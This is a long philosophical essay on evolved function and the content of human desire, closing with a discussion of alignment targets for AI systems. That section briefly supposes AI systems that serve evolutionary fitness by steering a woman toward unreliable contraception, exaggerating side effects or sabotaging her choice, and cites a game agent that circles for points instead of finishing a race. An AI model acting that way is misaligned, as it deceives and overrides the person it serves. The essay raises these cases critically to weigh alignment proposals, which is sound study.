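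Nanay's second objection is that our intentionality would not be derived even if selection did help to explain our traits. A shirt may be white partly because its owner avoided dripping coffee on it, but nobody would call its colour derived. The link between a design and a function is stronger. If someone designed a corkscrew, or the type to which a mass-produced corkscrew belongs, to open bottles, that is enough to explain why opening bottles is its function.

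A living person's heart is a harder case, because selection acted on her ancestors' hearts, not hers. Their history can explain her heart's function only if her heart belongs to the same type as theirs. Nanay argues that Dennett has no acceptable way to define the type. He can't define it by function, because function is what he is trying to explain, or by shape, because a fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, and a malformed heart is still a heart.

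Common descent seems a more promising way to define types, since two hearts might belong to the same type if the genes behind them are copies of the same original. But the genes behind an eagle's wing are copies of those behind an ancient amphibian's foreleg, and wings and forelegs are different types. Nanay thinks that counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because we would count the amphibian's eye as the same type as the eagle's eye, although the ancestor is equally distant. The only difference is that selection kept favouring eyes for the same thing but came to favour birds' forelimbs for something new. How recent an ancestor has to be therefore depends on the trait's function, so the explanation is circular. Nanay concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not.

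Teleosemantics also explains the function of a living person's craving by what selection favoured in her ancestors, so if this argument were sound against Dennett's comparison, it would make that explanation circular too. However, we seem able to avoid the circularity. We can trace the eagle's forelimb back through its ancestors and ask what selection most recently favoured it for, without first deciding which of those forelimbs were wings. The answer is flight. For the eye, the answer is seeing, which selection has favoured for much longer. Both answers rely on facts about past selection, not on the function of the eagle's own wing or eye. Some cases will be unclear, such as a wing that is gradually becoming a flipper, but they make the account vague rather than circular.

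In *Whose purposes?*, González de Prado Salas argues that evolutionary purposes belong to lineages, not to individual organisms or their traits, and so cannot satisfactorily explain intentionality. If so, that is a problem for teleosemantics, but also for the claim that people's desires are really for the spread of their genes, because that purpose would not belong to any person. Nanay's objections do not support that claim either, because if they succeed, selection has less to do with the content of our thoughts than Dennett supposes.

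Millikan agrees with Dennett that natural selection designed our minds. But Dennett thinks we understand design in nature by taking the intentional stance, as if nature had reasons, whereas Millikan thinks the intentional stance itself depends on design. When we predict what a creature will do by treating it as rational, we assume that selection designed it to be rational. If its behaviour had looked sensible only by accident, we would have no reason to expect it to keep looking sensible. She also denies that good design requires good thinking. Tortoises are not very smart, but growing a shell and pulling their heads inside it is an excellent way to stay alive.

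On her view, humans have no counterpart to the sleeper, whose robot can let her down because she has hopes for the future. Natural selection has no hopes, so a person who never has children may leave a biological function unfulfilled but does not let anyone down.

### One sense of "purpose"

Millikan's book *Varieties of Meaning* (2004) opens with an eye doctor trying to put drops in your eye while you keep blinking. The purpose of your intention is to keep the eye open, and the purpose of the blink reflex is to keep things out of it. As Trakakis explains in a review of the book, Millikan thinks these are purposes in the same sense, because both come from some form of selection. She disagrees with most people, who would say that the intention is a real purpose and that the reflex has a purpose only metaphorically.

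The example also shows that the purposes for which selection favoured a person's mechanisms may not appear among her explicit intentions, and may even conflict with them. Shea (2008), who also reviewed the book, says that it makes this point vividly.

Millikan thinks that purposes can come from learning as well as from the selection of genes. In *The Language–Thought Partnership*, she says that readers took her to trace all purposes to the selection of genes because she used to call proper functions "biological functions". In *Varieties of Purposive Behavior*, she imagines that someone smiles whenever you blink, and that this conditions you to blink more often. Your blinking then has the purpose of making that person smile, though no thought about smiles, conscious or unconscious, makes you blink.

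Unlike a conditioned blink, an intention works through inner representations. Millikan compares these with the honeybee's dance, which works like a map outside the bees that use it. A single animal that could make such a map inside itself and use it to find food would have a primitive kind of thought.

Human thought also differs from the bees' dance, which both reports where the nectar is and directs the bees to go there. People have separate beliefs and desires, which they combine by reasoning, so they can form intentions that none of their ancestors had. People can also think that something is not so, whereas the bees' system cannot deny that there is nectar in a certain place. An intention not to blink, or not to have children, depends on this ability.

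Millikan regards all this as a difference in how purposes are carried out, so she still counts intentional purposes as a kind of biological purpose. In *Varieties of Meaning*, she says that "no interesting theoretical line can be drawn" between the two. She also doesn't think that becoming aware of a purpose changes it. *Some Thoughts on Millikan's Varieties of Meaning*, a set of course notes, mentions her example of the preference for sweet foods. A person may learn why this preference evolved and still find sweet food as attractive as before.

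Culture may be a further source of purposes. A meme is something that spreads because people copy it, such as a tune, a fashion or an idea. In *On the Rumored Takeover by the Genes and the Memes*, Millikan asks how the purposes of genes and memes are related to a person's own. For example, a couple may decide against children partly because small families have become fashionable. Shea doubts that the functions found in biology extend directly to culture. The course notes raise a puzzle like the argument that every desire aims at fitness. If a meme's purpose is whatever causes people to copy it, why don't all memes have the single purpose of being copied? Presumably the answer is also similar. People copy a recipe because the food tastes good and a proverb because it is easy to remember, so these memes spread for different reasons.

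In *Purposes, Parts, and Persons*, the philosopher Subrena Smith (2020) distinguishes intentions from other biological purposes. She grants that intentions and the neural mechanisms behind them plausibly both have proper functions, but denies that intentions are purposeful only because they have such functions. She argues from the distinction between proximate and ultimate explanation. In her view, a person's intentions are proximately purposeful, whereas the neural mechanisms are ultimately purposeful. She concludes that intentions do not reduce to these mechanisms, even if we accept Millikan's idea of derived functions.

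*Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001) draws a different distinction, between what people do without being aware of any reasons and what they do because they are aware of reasons, and argues that the two need different kinds of explanation. A historical explanation like Millikan's might then suit the conditioned blink, while an explanation that cites the patient's beliefs and desires suits her effort to hold her eye open for the doctor.

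### Sex without children

Suppose a woman wants sex but has decided never to have children. She takes the contraceptive pill and does not become pregnant.

On Millikan's theory, the function of a conscious intention matches its content. The woman intends to avoid pregnancy, so her intention has fulfilled its function. Her sexual desire comes from mechanisms that spread because sex led to children. For Millikan, a mechanism's functions can include later steps in a chain of effects, so conception is one of the functions of these mechanisms, and the pill prevents it. The woman therefore has conflicting purposes, like the patient who is trying not to blink. This explains how contraception can give people what they intend and still defeat a biological function. The evolved purpose has no priority, since both are purposes in the same sense.

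But if the two purposes are so alike, someone could say that the woman wants a child in one way and doesn't want one in another. Most people would reply that conception is a purpose of certain mechanisms in her body and not something she wants. Millikan can say this too, because she distinguishes purposes that work through representations from those that do not, and the woman's plans represent pregnancy only as something to avoid. This reply assumes that the woman's sexual desire itself represents sex and not conception, which Millikan would have to show using her rule for content. It also relies on the distinction that Millikan calls uninteresting. A biologist studying how sexual desire evolved may not need that distinction, but anyone trying to find out what this woman wants needs it.

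Smith's distinction fits the case more easily. The woman's intentions explain why she arranges to meet her partner and collects her prescription. Conception is part of the ultimate explanation of why people have the mechanisms behind her sexual desire. So the pill need not frustrate anything she wants, and she would presumably agree.

However, the proximate–ultimate distinction usually separates two explanations of the same thing. We can seek an ultimate explanation of why humans evolved the ability to form intentions, and a proximate explanation of which signals activate the mechanisms behind sexual desire. The distinction therefore does not by itself show that intentions have one kind of purpose and neural mechanisms another. Smith also needs to explain what makes an intention purposeful if its biological function is not the whole answer, and the distinction does not do this.

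The disagreement matters less in this woman's case than it may seem. Millikan and Smith can agree that she avoided pregnancy, as she intended, and that her reproductive system did not produce a child, which is what such systems evolved to do.

Now suppose she runs out of pills, has sex anyway and becomes pregnant. The mechanisms behind her sexual desire have performed their evolved function, but her intention to avoid pregnancy has failed. Similarly, the blink reflex defeats the patient's intention when her eye shuts before the drops go in. The woman wanted sex enough to risk pregnancy, but this does not show that she secretly wanted a child, just as the blink does not show that the patient wanted to keep the drops out.

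## What people take themselves to want

The woman who takes the pill is surely the best authority on whether she wants a child. But "what a person takes herself to want" can mean what she sincerely says she wants, what she feels she wants, or what would end the desire. These are usually the same. A thirsty man says he wants water, can almost feel it in his mouth, and stops wanting it once he has drunk.

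What people say they want, what they feel drawn to, and what would end their desire can all differ. Suppose a woman on a diet has slept badly. In the afternoon she sincerely tells a colleague that she wants a walk, but as she puts on her coat, she keeps picturing the iced buns in the bakery window. A bun would not help for long, because she lacks sleep, and half an hour's nap would end her restlessness. Anyone who contrasts a desire's evolved function with its felt object has to say which of these three things they mean by what people feel they want.

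### Whatever ends the restlessness

An observer can find out what makes a desire stop without asking the person anything. Russell based a theory of desire on this in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921). He thought that the truth required an "almost complete reversal" of people's natural view of a desire as an attitude towards something imagined.

Russell starts with animals, and defines a behaviour-cycle as a series of movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until that result comes about, unless death, an accident or a new cycle interrupts it. The cycle's purpose is the result that ends it, normally by leaving the animal quiet for a time. The animal desires that purpose while the cycle lasts, but need not have it in mind. A bird building its first nest cannot foresee the chicks it will feed there, so Russell supposes that an impulse towards each action drives it.

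Russell thinks human desires work in the same way. Hunger begins as a discomfort, meaning a sensation that causes movements likely to end it. A hungry man becomes restless, notices the smell of cooking, and may drift towards the kitchen before he tells himself that he is hungry. For Russell, a desire is conscious when it comes with a true belief about what will end the discomfort. People can easily be wrong about this, since only experience shows what makes a discomfort stop. By this standard the tired woman wants a nap, and both her words and her mental pictures are misleading.

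Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if a man wants an apple and a punch in the stomach takes away his appetite, Bertrand Russell's theory of desire implies that he wanted the punch. Griffin (2015), in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, calls the objection seemingly overwhelming. He also finds it puzzling that Russell held the theory, because Russell had earlier used essentially the same argument against the philosopher William James.

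In *Ludwig's Punch and Bertie's Comeback*, Baumann finds two complaints in the example. One is that the punch ends the man's appetite without giving him any relief. Baumann thinks Russell can answer this by counting only relief that results from behaviour the discomfort caused. That would rule out both the punch and a falling branch that happens to scratch someone's itchy elbow.

The other complaint is that even real relief is not the same as getting what one wanted. Wittgenstein pointed out that someone can say he wished for an apple but was satisfied by a pear. If his wish had been for whatever relieved it, he would have been wishing for a pear all along. But a wish for an apple already specifies what would fulfil it, so he does not have to wait and see what he wished for. Baumann thinks this refutes Russell's theory.

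A desire can also continue after it is fulfilled, or end without being fulfilled. Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, mentions salted peanuts, which make people want more of them, and sour grapes, which people stop wanting because they cannot have them. A desire can also simply lapse, as in *Desire and Satisfaction*, where Tom wants to eat but loses the desire and goes to bed without eating. On the standard view his desire is frustrated because he did not eat, but that seems wrong. According to *Desire and Satisfaction*, some philosophers respond that the content of such a desire is conditional, and that Tom wanted, roughly, to eat if he still felt like it. Whether or not they are right, nobody would say that Tom had wanted to lose his appetite.

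### The rewards of success

In *The Normal Rewards of Success* (1991), Jamie Whyte tried to repair the theory by adding that success encourages people to repeat what they did. Chandler (2006), in *Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions*, states the idea roughly as follows. A result G is the satisfaction condition of a desire D if and only if:

- D causes some action A, A causes G, and G brings D to an end; and
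- the ending of D makes D more likely to cause A in future.

A man who wants chocolate goes to the fridge and finds some. Getting the chocolate ends his desire, and the next time he wants chocolate he is more likely to go to the fridge. The punch fails the second condition, because nobody becomes keener to do whatever led to a punch. Chandler gives two similar cases. A glass of sour milk can end a desire for food, and a lifetime of failure can end a burning ambition, but neither encourages people to repeat what led to it.

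Under the rule, the woman with the sugar-free jelly was craving something like the jelly, because it ended her craving and she went back to the same shelf the next day. Her ancestors' need for energy is irrelevant to what she craved.

Whyte himself saw that the rule fails when people do not know what they have. If someone slips cherries into a woman's handbag unnoticed, her desire to own cherries is fulfilled, but the desire remains and she learns nothing. If she wants real cherries but eats convincing imitations, her desire goes away and she returns to the same shop, although she did not get what she wanted. Whyte therefore added that the reward must come under normal conditions. A result counts only if it would still end the desire and encourage the person to repeat the action however much their perception improved. A woman with sharper senses would notice the cherries in her bag and reject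 the imitations.

Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that the repair is circular, because we have to know what someone wants before we can say what would count as an improvement in her perception. Whyte could reply that an improvement is any greater ability to tell things apart, but that would include far too much, such as the power to distinguish individual atoms, which has nothing to do with whether someone wants cherries. A finer sense of taste might also change what someone wants. Suppose the woman with the jelly acquired a tongue that could tell sugar from sweetener, and the jelly no longer pleased her. The test wouldn't show whether she had wanted sugar all along or the new tongue had given her a new preference.

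The rule also requires every desire to end by being fulfilled, but many cannot. A person who wants to be cremated, for example, will not be alive to feel the reward when it happens. Whyte therefore uses his rule first to determine the contents of certain basic desires. Those desires fix the truth conditions of the beliefs that serve them, and those beliefs then fix the contents of the remaining desires.

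Chandler argues that this cannot work. Whyte defines a belief's truth condition as whatever would make an action succeed for any desire the belief might serve. To apply the definition to a belief about the local crematorium, we would need to know the contents of all those desires. One of them is the desire to be cremated, whose content we are trying to find out. Whyte could avoid the circle by letting the basic desires alone fix the truth condition, but basic desires may not need very precise beliefs. Hunger might explain why a belief is about something edible in the fridge, but it would hardly explain why the belief is about a wedding cake.

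The rule works best for simple urges. Scratching relieves an itch whether or not anyone forms a belief about it, so no one can be deceived by an imitation. People can also use the rule to discover that they were wrong about a craving. Someone who thinks she wants real cherries may find that imitations please her just as much even when she knows what they are, and conclude that she only wanted the taste.

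Baumann suggests why relief is such good evidence. It would be very odd for someone to say, "I want to eat an apple, but that won't satisfy me in any way," even though this could be true, since the apple might disappoint her. A rational person who believes that she wants something also expects it to satisfy her in some respect, and if she becomes convinced that it won't, she has a reason to give up the wish. Baumann's point connects these two beliefs, but it doesn't make relief the thing she wants. It also seems too strong for a desire to be cremated, which people can have without expecting to feel anything.

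### What the experience of wanting presents

Unlike relief, which comes after a desire, the experience of wanting is there while the desire lasts. Some philosophers think all mental content ultimately comes from conscious experience. On their view, seeing a clear sky presents something blue simply because of what the experience is like, not because of any fact about causes or ancestors.

Angela Mendelovici defends a theory of this kind in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018). Her mismatch argument targets theories that explain a state's content by its relation to something in the environment, including teleosemantics if it picks out content in this way. She argues that we can often tell what a state represents without a theory of content, by attending to our experience and to how the state affects our reasoning. An experience of blue seems to present a simple quality spread over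 a surface, but colour vision responds to something like the surface's tendency to reflect some wavelengths of light more than others. Nothing in the experience seems to be about wavelengths, and people who see blue do not draw conclusions about them. Mendelovici concludes that a theory assigns the wrong content if it implies that the experience represents a pattern of reflected light.

Teleosemanticists can reply that they are explaining what the experience refers to, not how the experience presents it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories are generally theories of reference and do not usually try to explain how people grasp meanings or are conscious of them. Their proponents also tend to think that recognising our own mental states does not make us experts on their nature, just as recognising water does not make us experts on its chemistry. Perhaps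 blueness is a way of reflecting light, and vision presents it as something simpler.

This reply is reasonable for colour but does not work well for desire. A craving for cake feels like a desire for cake, or perhaps for a sweet taste, not for energy. Someone who holds that the craving is for energy cannot explain this mismatch by saying that cake is how energy looks to a person who wants it, because eating cake and gaining energy are separate events. The mismatch argument is therefore stronger for desire than for colour, provided that the desire is taken to be for a late effect of eating the cake, such as gaining energy. If it is taken to be for eating something sweet, little mismatch remains.

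Like Artiga's theory, most teleological theories are meant to preserve everyday judgements about content, according to the Encyclopedia. A large mismatch with those judgements therefore counts against them, even if experience doesn't give a desire its content.

Experience is also a worse guide to desire than it is to colour. The tired woman pictured buns, but hunger can also feel like irritation with one's colleagues, and some longings do not seem to present anything definite. Even a vivid feeling may not be precise enough to show what someone wants. Wanting one candidate to win an election may feel just like wanting a rival to lose, although a third candidate's victory would fulfil only the second desire. People also go on wanting things when they feel nothing. A mother who is fast asleep still wants her son to recover from his illness. A defender of the experience-based theory might say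 that she is only disposed to have a conscious desire when she wakes, but most people would say that she wants it while she sleeps.

Experience gives us good reason to deny that ordinary cravings are for energy or descendants, but it may not be enough to determine whether a craving is for cake or for sweetness. A woman can enjoy the thought of something sweet even if her experience doesn't determine whether it has to contain sugar.

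### The machine in Panama

Dennett thinks people have no special authority over what their own thoughts mean. He argues for this using the example of an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a coin of the right size, weight and material, the machine goes into a state that we can describe as registering a quarter. A good enough metal slug causes the same state. The machine's response to the slug counts as a mistake only because its designers and owners want it to detect quarters.

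Suppose someone takes the machine to Panama without changing its internal workings. According to a source Dennett trusted, vending machines could not distinguish American quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck both from the same stock. If a Panamanian drinks company chose the machine because it would accept quarter-balboas, the same state now registers a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug. If the machine arrived by mistake, its first acceptance of a coin there has no meaning.

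Many philosophers accept this for machines but think people are different. Dennett disagrees, and imagines a man called Jones who unknowingly travels to a planet where animals called schmorses look exactly like horses. When Jones sees one, is he wrongly thinking it is a horse, or rightly thinking it is a schmorse? Philosophers such as Fodor and Searle believe there must be a definite answer, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks Jones is just a more sophisticated version of the machine, so the same practical rules of interpretation apply to both. If Dennett is right, Jones cannot settle the question by looking inwards.

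Unlike the machine, Jones can say what he is thinking. When he says "I think that's a horse", he uses the same concept to report the thought as he used to have it, so if his history makes the thought about horses, it makes the report about horses too. Tyler Burge defended this kind of answer in 1988. On this view, people can know what they think without knowing the outside facts that give their thoughts content, much as someone can know that she wants water without knowing any chemistry.

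Burge's answer preserves a person's authority over what she wants when she forms the desire by using her concepts. The dieter who decides to look for a sugar-free jelly uses the concept of sugar both in the decision and in describing it, so she can hardly be wrong that she wants the jelly to be free of sugar. But she did not form an inherited craving by thinking about cake. When she says the craving is for cake, the word "cake" gets its meaning from her language and her past dealings with cakes. The craving may have got its object in some other way, so her report might not match it.

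### Being wrong about one desire and about all of them

People are often wrong about their motives. Russell thought we discover our own motives the way we discover other people's, by watching what we do and inferring what desire would explain it. He expected people to make mistakes when they have little experience of a desire, as with early sexual desire, or have learned to suppress an impulse before noticing where it leads.

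Russell's main example is a man whose lover has left him. The man wants revenge, but he is too vain to admit how badly he is hurt and too fond of thinking himself humane. He feels restless and decides that he wants to travel round the world. The trip disappoints him until he hears that someone has jilted her in turn. He believes that he feels sorry for her, and suddenly finds the tropical islands much more beautiful. Russell thinks the man's mistake gave him a real but secondary desire to travel, because believing that we want something often makes us want it. That desire could send him round the world without giving him much satisfaction.

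Papineau describes a woman who keeps returning to the same spot in a park and is not sure why. She may go for the flowers or for the restful atmosphere, and everyday psychology might not be able to decide which. He thinks the teleological theory can, because there is still a fact about which effect of her earlier visits led her to keep the desire. On this theory, if the restful atmosphere led her to keep it, then she wants the restful atmosphere and not the flowers.

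In these cases people overlook a desire that would make sense to them if they discovered it, but they are right about most of their other desires at the time. The jilted man knows that he wants a ticket and a cabin with a window, and the woman in the park knows when she wants to sit down. It would be far more extreme to say that people are wrong about nearly everything they want, and that no one who asks for water, sleep or company really wants it. We could not detect such an error from behaviour, as we could the jilted man's, because people who ask for water drink it when they get it and then stop asking.

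Papineau's account of the evidence for teleosemantics also counts against errors on this scale. He presents the theory as a discovery about what desires are, like the discovery that water is H₂O, rather than an analysis of what people mean by "desire". Chemists had to show that most of what people called water was H₂O before they could tell anyone that a particular sample was not water. In the same way, he says, the theory must match most everyday judgements about what people want before it can overturn any of them. If it implied that nearly all those judgements were false, we would have no reason to think it was a theory of desire. The theory could still imply that people are wrong about one kind of desire, for example that everyone's cravings for sweet food are really for sugar, as long as it matched most of their other judgements about what they want.

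### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by chance, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, which philosophers call Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and appears to greet his friends and write philosophy. Davidson said that it could not recognise anyone, because it had never met them, and that he could not see how it had any thoughts. His argument, which did not involve natural selection, was that words and thoughts depend on past dealings with the things they are about.

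Teleosemantics seems to imply that an accidental double of a person has no desires, as Millikan accepted for her own double. Suppose Swampman, Davidson's accidental double, arrives at the house with an empty stomach, eats some cake from the fridge and sits down contentedly. Russell would say that it wanted food. Someone who bases content on experience would agree, as long as Swampman is conscious and its experience is like Davidson's. But if a desire's object depends on a history of selection, Swampman didn't want anything, because it has no such history.

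Many philosophers find it absurd to say that Swampman has no desires. One reply is that two physically identical people can want different things. If the lakes and rivers on another planet contained a different liquid that looked and tasted like water, a person's double there would want that liquid, not H₂O. Papineau thinks this reply is inadequate, because people who have never heard of teleosemantics can be persuaded that the double's desires would be different, but still find it unnatural to say that Swampman has none. He therefore accepts that the case counts somewhat against the theory.

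He then questions whether we really imagine Swampman as a creature that exists by accident. We may be half thinking of him as something a god or an ingenious philosopher put together, and a designed creature's states could have functions. But his main defence is that a scientific account of desire can correct some of our intuitions, just as chemistry can correct our judgements about what is water. That seems fair for Swampman, who has never existed, since we can deny that he wants cake without changing our minds about any real person.

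The defence leaves a difficulty about explanation. We say that Davidson would have gone to the fridge because he wanted something to eat. A brain state identical to Davidson's sends Swampman to the same fridge, so history does not seem necessary to explain the movement. A teleosemanticist can answer that history explains why the state leads to food. Davidson has states that send him to food when he is hungry because such states fed his ancestors, or fed him when he was younger, while Swampman has them by luck.

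Swampman could still acquire desires, because Papineau allows learning to give desires their functions. If it kept going to the fridge because earlier trips had brought it food, it would come to want food. Its experience would not have to change when this happened. If asked on the first day and again a month later what it wanted from the fridge, it would give the same answer, but on this theory only the later answer would be true.

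## What an AI would serve if it followed evolved function

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on suitable goals. It is partly technical, because developers need reliable ways to give a system a goal, and partly normative, because they have to choose the goal. According to Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, technical proposals often assume that an AI should satisfy human preferences, without saying exactly what those are. If people's desires were really for energy or descendants, an AI that satisfied those desires perfectly might do things that people had never asked for and would try to stop.

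This worry rests on two premises.

1. The object of a human desire is its ancestral function.
2. An aligned AI should promote the objects of human desires.
3. So an aligned AI should promote the ancestral functions of human desires.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but someone who rejects either premise loses this reason to accept the conclusion. The first premise is alarming only if a desire's function is one of its later effects, such as energy or more copies of a person's genes. Papineau's version picks an early effect, so an AI that promoted the function of a craving for cake would bring the person something sweet.

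The second premise sounds plausible partly because it is ambiguous. If we say that an AI should promote what people's desires are "for", we may mean what people want or what the mechanisms behind their desires evolved to do. Only giving people what they want is a familiar way of helping them, so someone who recommends promoting the evolved function needs a separate argument.

### Six possible targets

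An alignment target is whatever developers build an AI system to promote or respect on people's behalf. The second premise assumes that the target should be people's desires, but there are other options. Suppose the woman who has decided never to have children asks an AI system to help her choose a contraceptive. The system could follow her instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, the preferences she would have if she were informed and rational, her interests, or a set of moral values.

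Instructions alone are a poor target because people leave so much unsaid. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and it did, including his food. An AI that had learned to get a high score in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. If the woman asks for the most reliable way to avoid pregnancy, a system that took her literally might tell her never to have sex again, while one that followed her intention would understand that she wants to have sex without becoming pregnant.

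The system could also infer her preferences from what she does, but many preferences can fit the same behaviour. If she often forgets to take her pills, she may be busy, or she may half want a baby. The system could instead aim at what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts, for example that pills fail more often than implants, mainly because people forget to take them. Even informed people sometimes prefer things that harm them or others, which is a reason to consider a person's interests, such as her health, her friendships and her control over her own life. Moral values could also take other people's claims into account, and could combine several of the other targets, for example by requiring the system to follow a user's wishes unless this would harm someone else.

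An AI could follow the woman's instructions, intentions or interests without treating the evolved function of her desires as a goal, so the second premise is optional. Someone who holds the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare might reintroduce it by appealing to her interests, because they think that what is good for her depends on what she desires. But they would still need the first premise to reach the conclusion about ancestral functions. A claim about function also does not support the second premise by itself, since defenders of the etiological account accept that functions alone do not imply what anyone ought to do.

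The best target may also depend on what the system can do. Dale and Saad see nothing obviously wrong with a personal assistant that follows its owner's preferences, as long as it can't significantly affect anyone else. But a system that could shape the future of humanity should not depend on one person's whims.

### The contraceptive request

Anyone who still wants to use evolution as a guide has to say which product of evolution the AI should serve. How the AI should respond to the woman's request depends heavily on the answer.

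If a woman asked about contraception, an AI that served her fitness would usually try to get her pregnant. It might recommend the least reliable method or exaggerate the side effects of the others. But fitness also includes help given to relatives. By the usual count, a woman shares half of her genes with her child and a quarter with her full sister's child. Having one child fewer would therefore not reduce her fitness if the time and money she saved enabled her sister to raise two more. The AI would then help her choose a contraceptive, but because of the effect on her fitness rather than because of her decision.

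Fitness would be an even stranger target for an AI with many users. Selection depends on how well a genetic variant does compared with its rivals, so the AI could increase the share of one person's genes in the next generation only by reducing someone else's.

An AI that served ancestral benefits would first have to identify them. Sexual desire led to conception, but it may also have kept couples together while they raised their children. If the relevant benefit is conception, the AI would work against a woman who wants to use contraception, as it would if it served fitness. If the benefit is the bond between partners, a good contraceptive might help by removing a source of anxiety. Both effects could have helped the desire to spread, so its history may not determine which one the AI should promote. Philosophers can leave this functional indeterminacy unresolved, but an AI has to recommend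 something, so its developers would have to choose a benefit without guidance from evolutionary history.

An AI could instead serve the woman's evolved dispositions as they operate today. She enjoys sex and dislikes pain and nausea, so the AI would look for a method that did not make her ill or spoil the sex. This is much closer to what she asked for. It also differs from promoting whatever effects her desires now have. The Alignment Forum's page *evolutionary psychology* gives the example of people whose night together mainly helps keep a bar, a hotel and a condom manufacturer in business. They were not aiming at that effect, and it does not explain how they came to have the genes behind their behaviour.

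But the woman may also be afraid of needles, and she may feel tenderness when she holds a friend's baby. An AI that gave all her evolved dispositions equal weight might steer her away from an implant, or tell her she would enjoy being a mother. It would treat her decision not to have children as just one more influence on her behaviour.

An AI that served her reflective aims would give that decision more weight. It would tell her how often each method fails and ask about her health and whether she wants to be able to change her mind. If she was afraid of needles but still thought an implant was best, it would help her get one. But it might replace her judgement with its own guess about what she would think after more reflection. People often tell women who don't want children that they will change their minds, and an AI could make the same prediction sound scientific. It would do better to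 give her the information and let her decide.

### Rewards and what people learn to value

Proposals that use evolved psychology to define human values tend to aim at people's present dispositions rather than at fitness. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin (2021) points out that people value things by choosing them, desiring them and judging them to be good, and that their brains may also assign values to actions and outcomes without their noticing. He asks whether an AI should learn a person's reward function, which he defines as her innate disposition to treat stimuli as valuable when she learns what to value. Food, sex and some social contact are rewards in this sense, and injury and illness are negative rewards. People have to learn to value ice-cream, books and particular friends.

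Butlin describes a person's reward function as containing her most fundamental values, because her other values develop from it. His examples do not include conception. If a woman's reward function responds to sex but not to conception, an AI that served that function would have no reason to oppose contraception.

He tests a target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person. A life with plenty of reward would presumably include enough food, good relationships and little physical suffering. It would also include acquiring knowledge and skills if, as some researchers think, making progress in learning is itself rewarding. Otherwise, it might seem to lack knowledge and achievement.

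Butlin also gives reasons for doubt. In standard reinforcement learning theory, an agent receives reward from its environment. But people generate their own reward signals, so on one view the agent is only part of the mind, and the rest of the brain belongs to its environment. Brain stimulation could then produce a life full of reward without food or friends. If reward is simply pleasure, a person could have a high-reward life in the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which provides enjoyable but simulated experiences. People may also have several reward functions, one for each learning system, or none.

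On Butlin's test, an evolved disposition matters only to the extent that following it would be good for the person who has it. If a person's reward function favoured a life in the experience machine, Butlin would count that against using the reward function as a target.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, also begins with reward but identifies human values with something people learn from it. He thinks preferences, as economists define them, leave out too much. In one experiment, children pointed at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and received the other one. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five treats even though they understood the rule. An AI that inferred their preferences from their choices alone would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

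Reinforcement learning distinguishes reward from value. The value of a state is the future reward an agent can expect from it, given how the agent will behave. Opening the fridge can therefore have value for a hungry person, although only the food is rewarding. Sotala suggests that the brain groups situations in which a person has received rewards into concepts, and attaches positive or negative feelings to those concepts. He defines human values as these concepts. People come to value what the concepts cover for its own sake, and some of these values survive after the original reward has gone.

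The psychologist Haidt tells a story about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception and come to no harm. Most people immediately condemn them. Some mention birth defects, although the contraception makes pregnancy very unlikely. Sotala suggests that the idea of sex with a sibling has acquired strong negative feelings, perhaps through the Westermarck effect. On this definition, people value avoiding the act, even when it could not lead to the harm that made the aversion useful.

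Sotala's AI would find out what a person finds rewarding, map the feelings attached to her concepts, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. If the AI was unsure about an outcome, it could estimate how rewarding she would find living with it, and so how much she would come to value it. This step could be a problem for the woman choosing a contraceptive. Many parents come to love children they did not plan to have, so an AI might reason that she would be glad of a baby once it arrived.

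Sotala proposes a safeguard that should prevent this. The AI would use a person's existing values to judge its own actions as well as their outcomes. For example, it could not rewrite someone's brain to give them more reward if their values would not approve of the change. By the same test, it could not sabotage the woman's contraception on the grounds that she would be happy afterwards.

The definition is preliminary, as Sotala says. It focuses on what people like, although people can want things they do not like, and it does not fully explain why they act against desires they endorse. This gap matters because an AI most needs a theory of human values when a person's desires conflict.

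### Values as evolved adaptations

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, independent alignment researcher Roger Dearnaley proposed a definition of human values that refers directly to evolution. He imagines AI systems aligned well enough to want to learn human values, which ask people to define them. His answer is that human values are people's evolved adaptations concerning which outcomes they prefer. These include a liking for flowers, parks and mild weather, and a concern for honesty and freedom. Some serve the individual, such as wanting all the money in the bank, while others help groups cooperate, such as accepting that most of the money belongs to other people.

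Dearnaley thinks these adaptations give only an approximate partial ordering of outcomes, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open. For example, people's shared moral intuitions rank both a free society and a close-knit society above human extinction, but may not rank the two societies against each other. Two of the six possible orders fit those intuitions, both with extinction last. An AI could use any scale of value that gave either order.

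Dearnaley says that fitness itself is not the target, but only in a parenthesis while discussing adaptations that suit modern life badly, such as a love of sugar and fat that leads to diabetes and heart attacks. An AI could respect that love and let people eat themselves to death, follow the values people would have if they had evolved to suit their present environment perfectly, look for a compromise, or develop better versions of the weight-loss drug Ozempic. He notes that even perfectly adapted values would differ from fitness, because there are limits to what evolution can fit into a human brain.

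Dearnaley thinks evolutionary psychology cannot settle which of these the AI should do, but that human societies have an answer. They usually let people do what they want when the stakes are low, and use warning labels and social pressure when the stakes are higher. Most people want this, because they like sugar and fat but do not want to die. He concludes that when an adaptation has become seriously harmful and there is no easy remedy, an AI should consult people's informed reflection.

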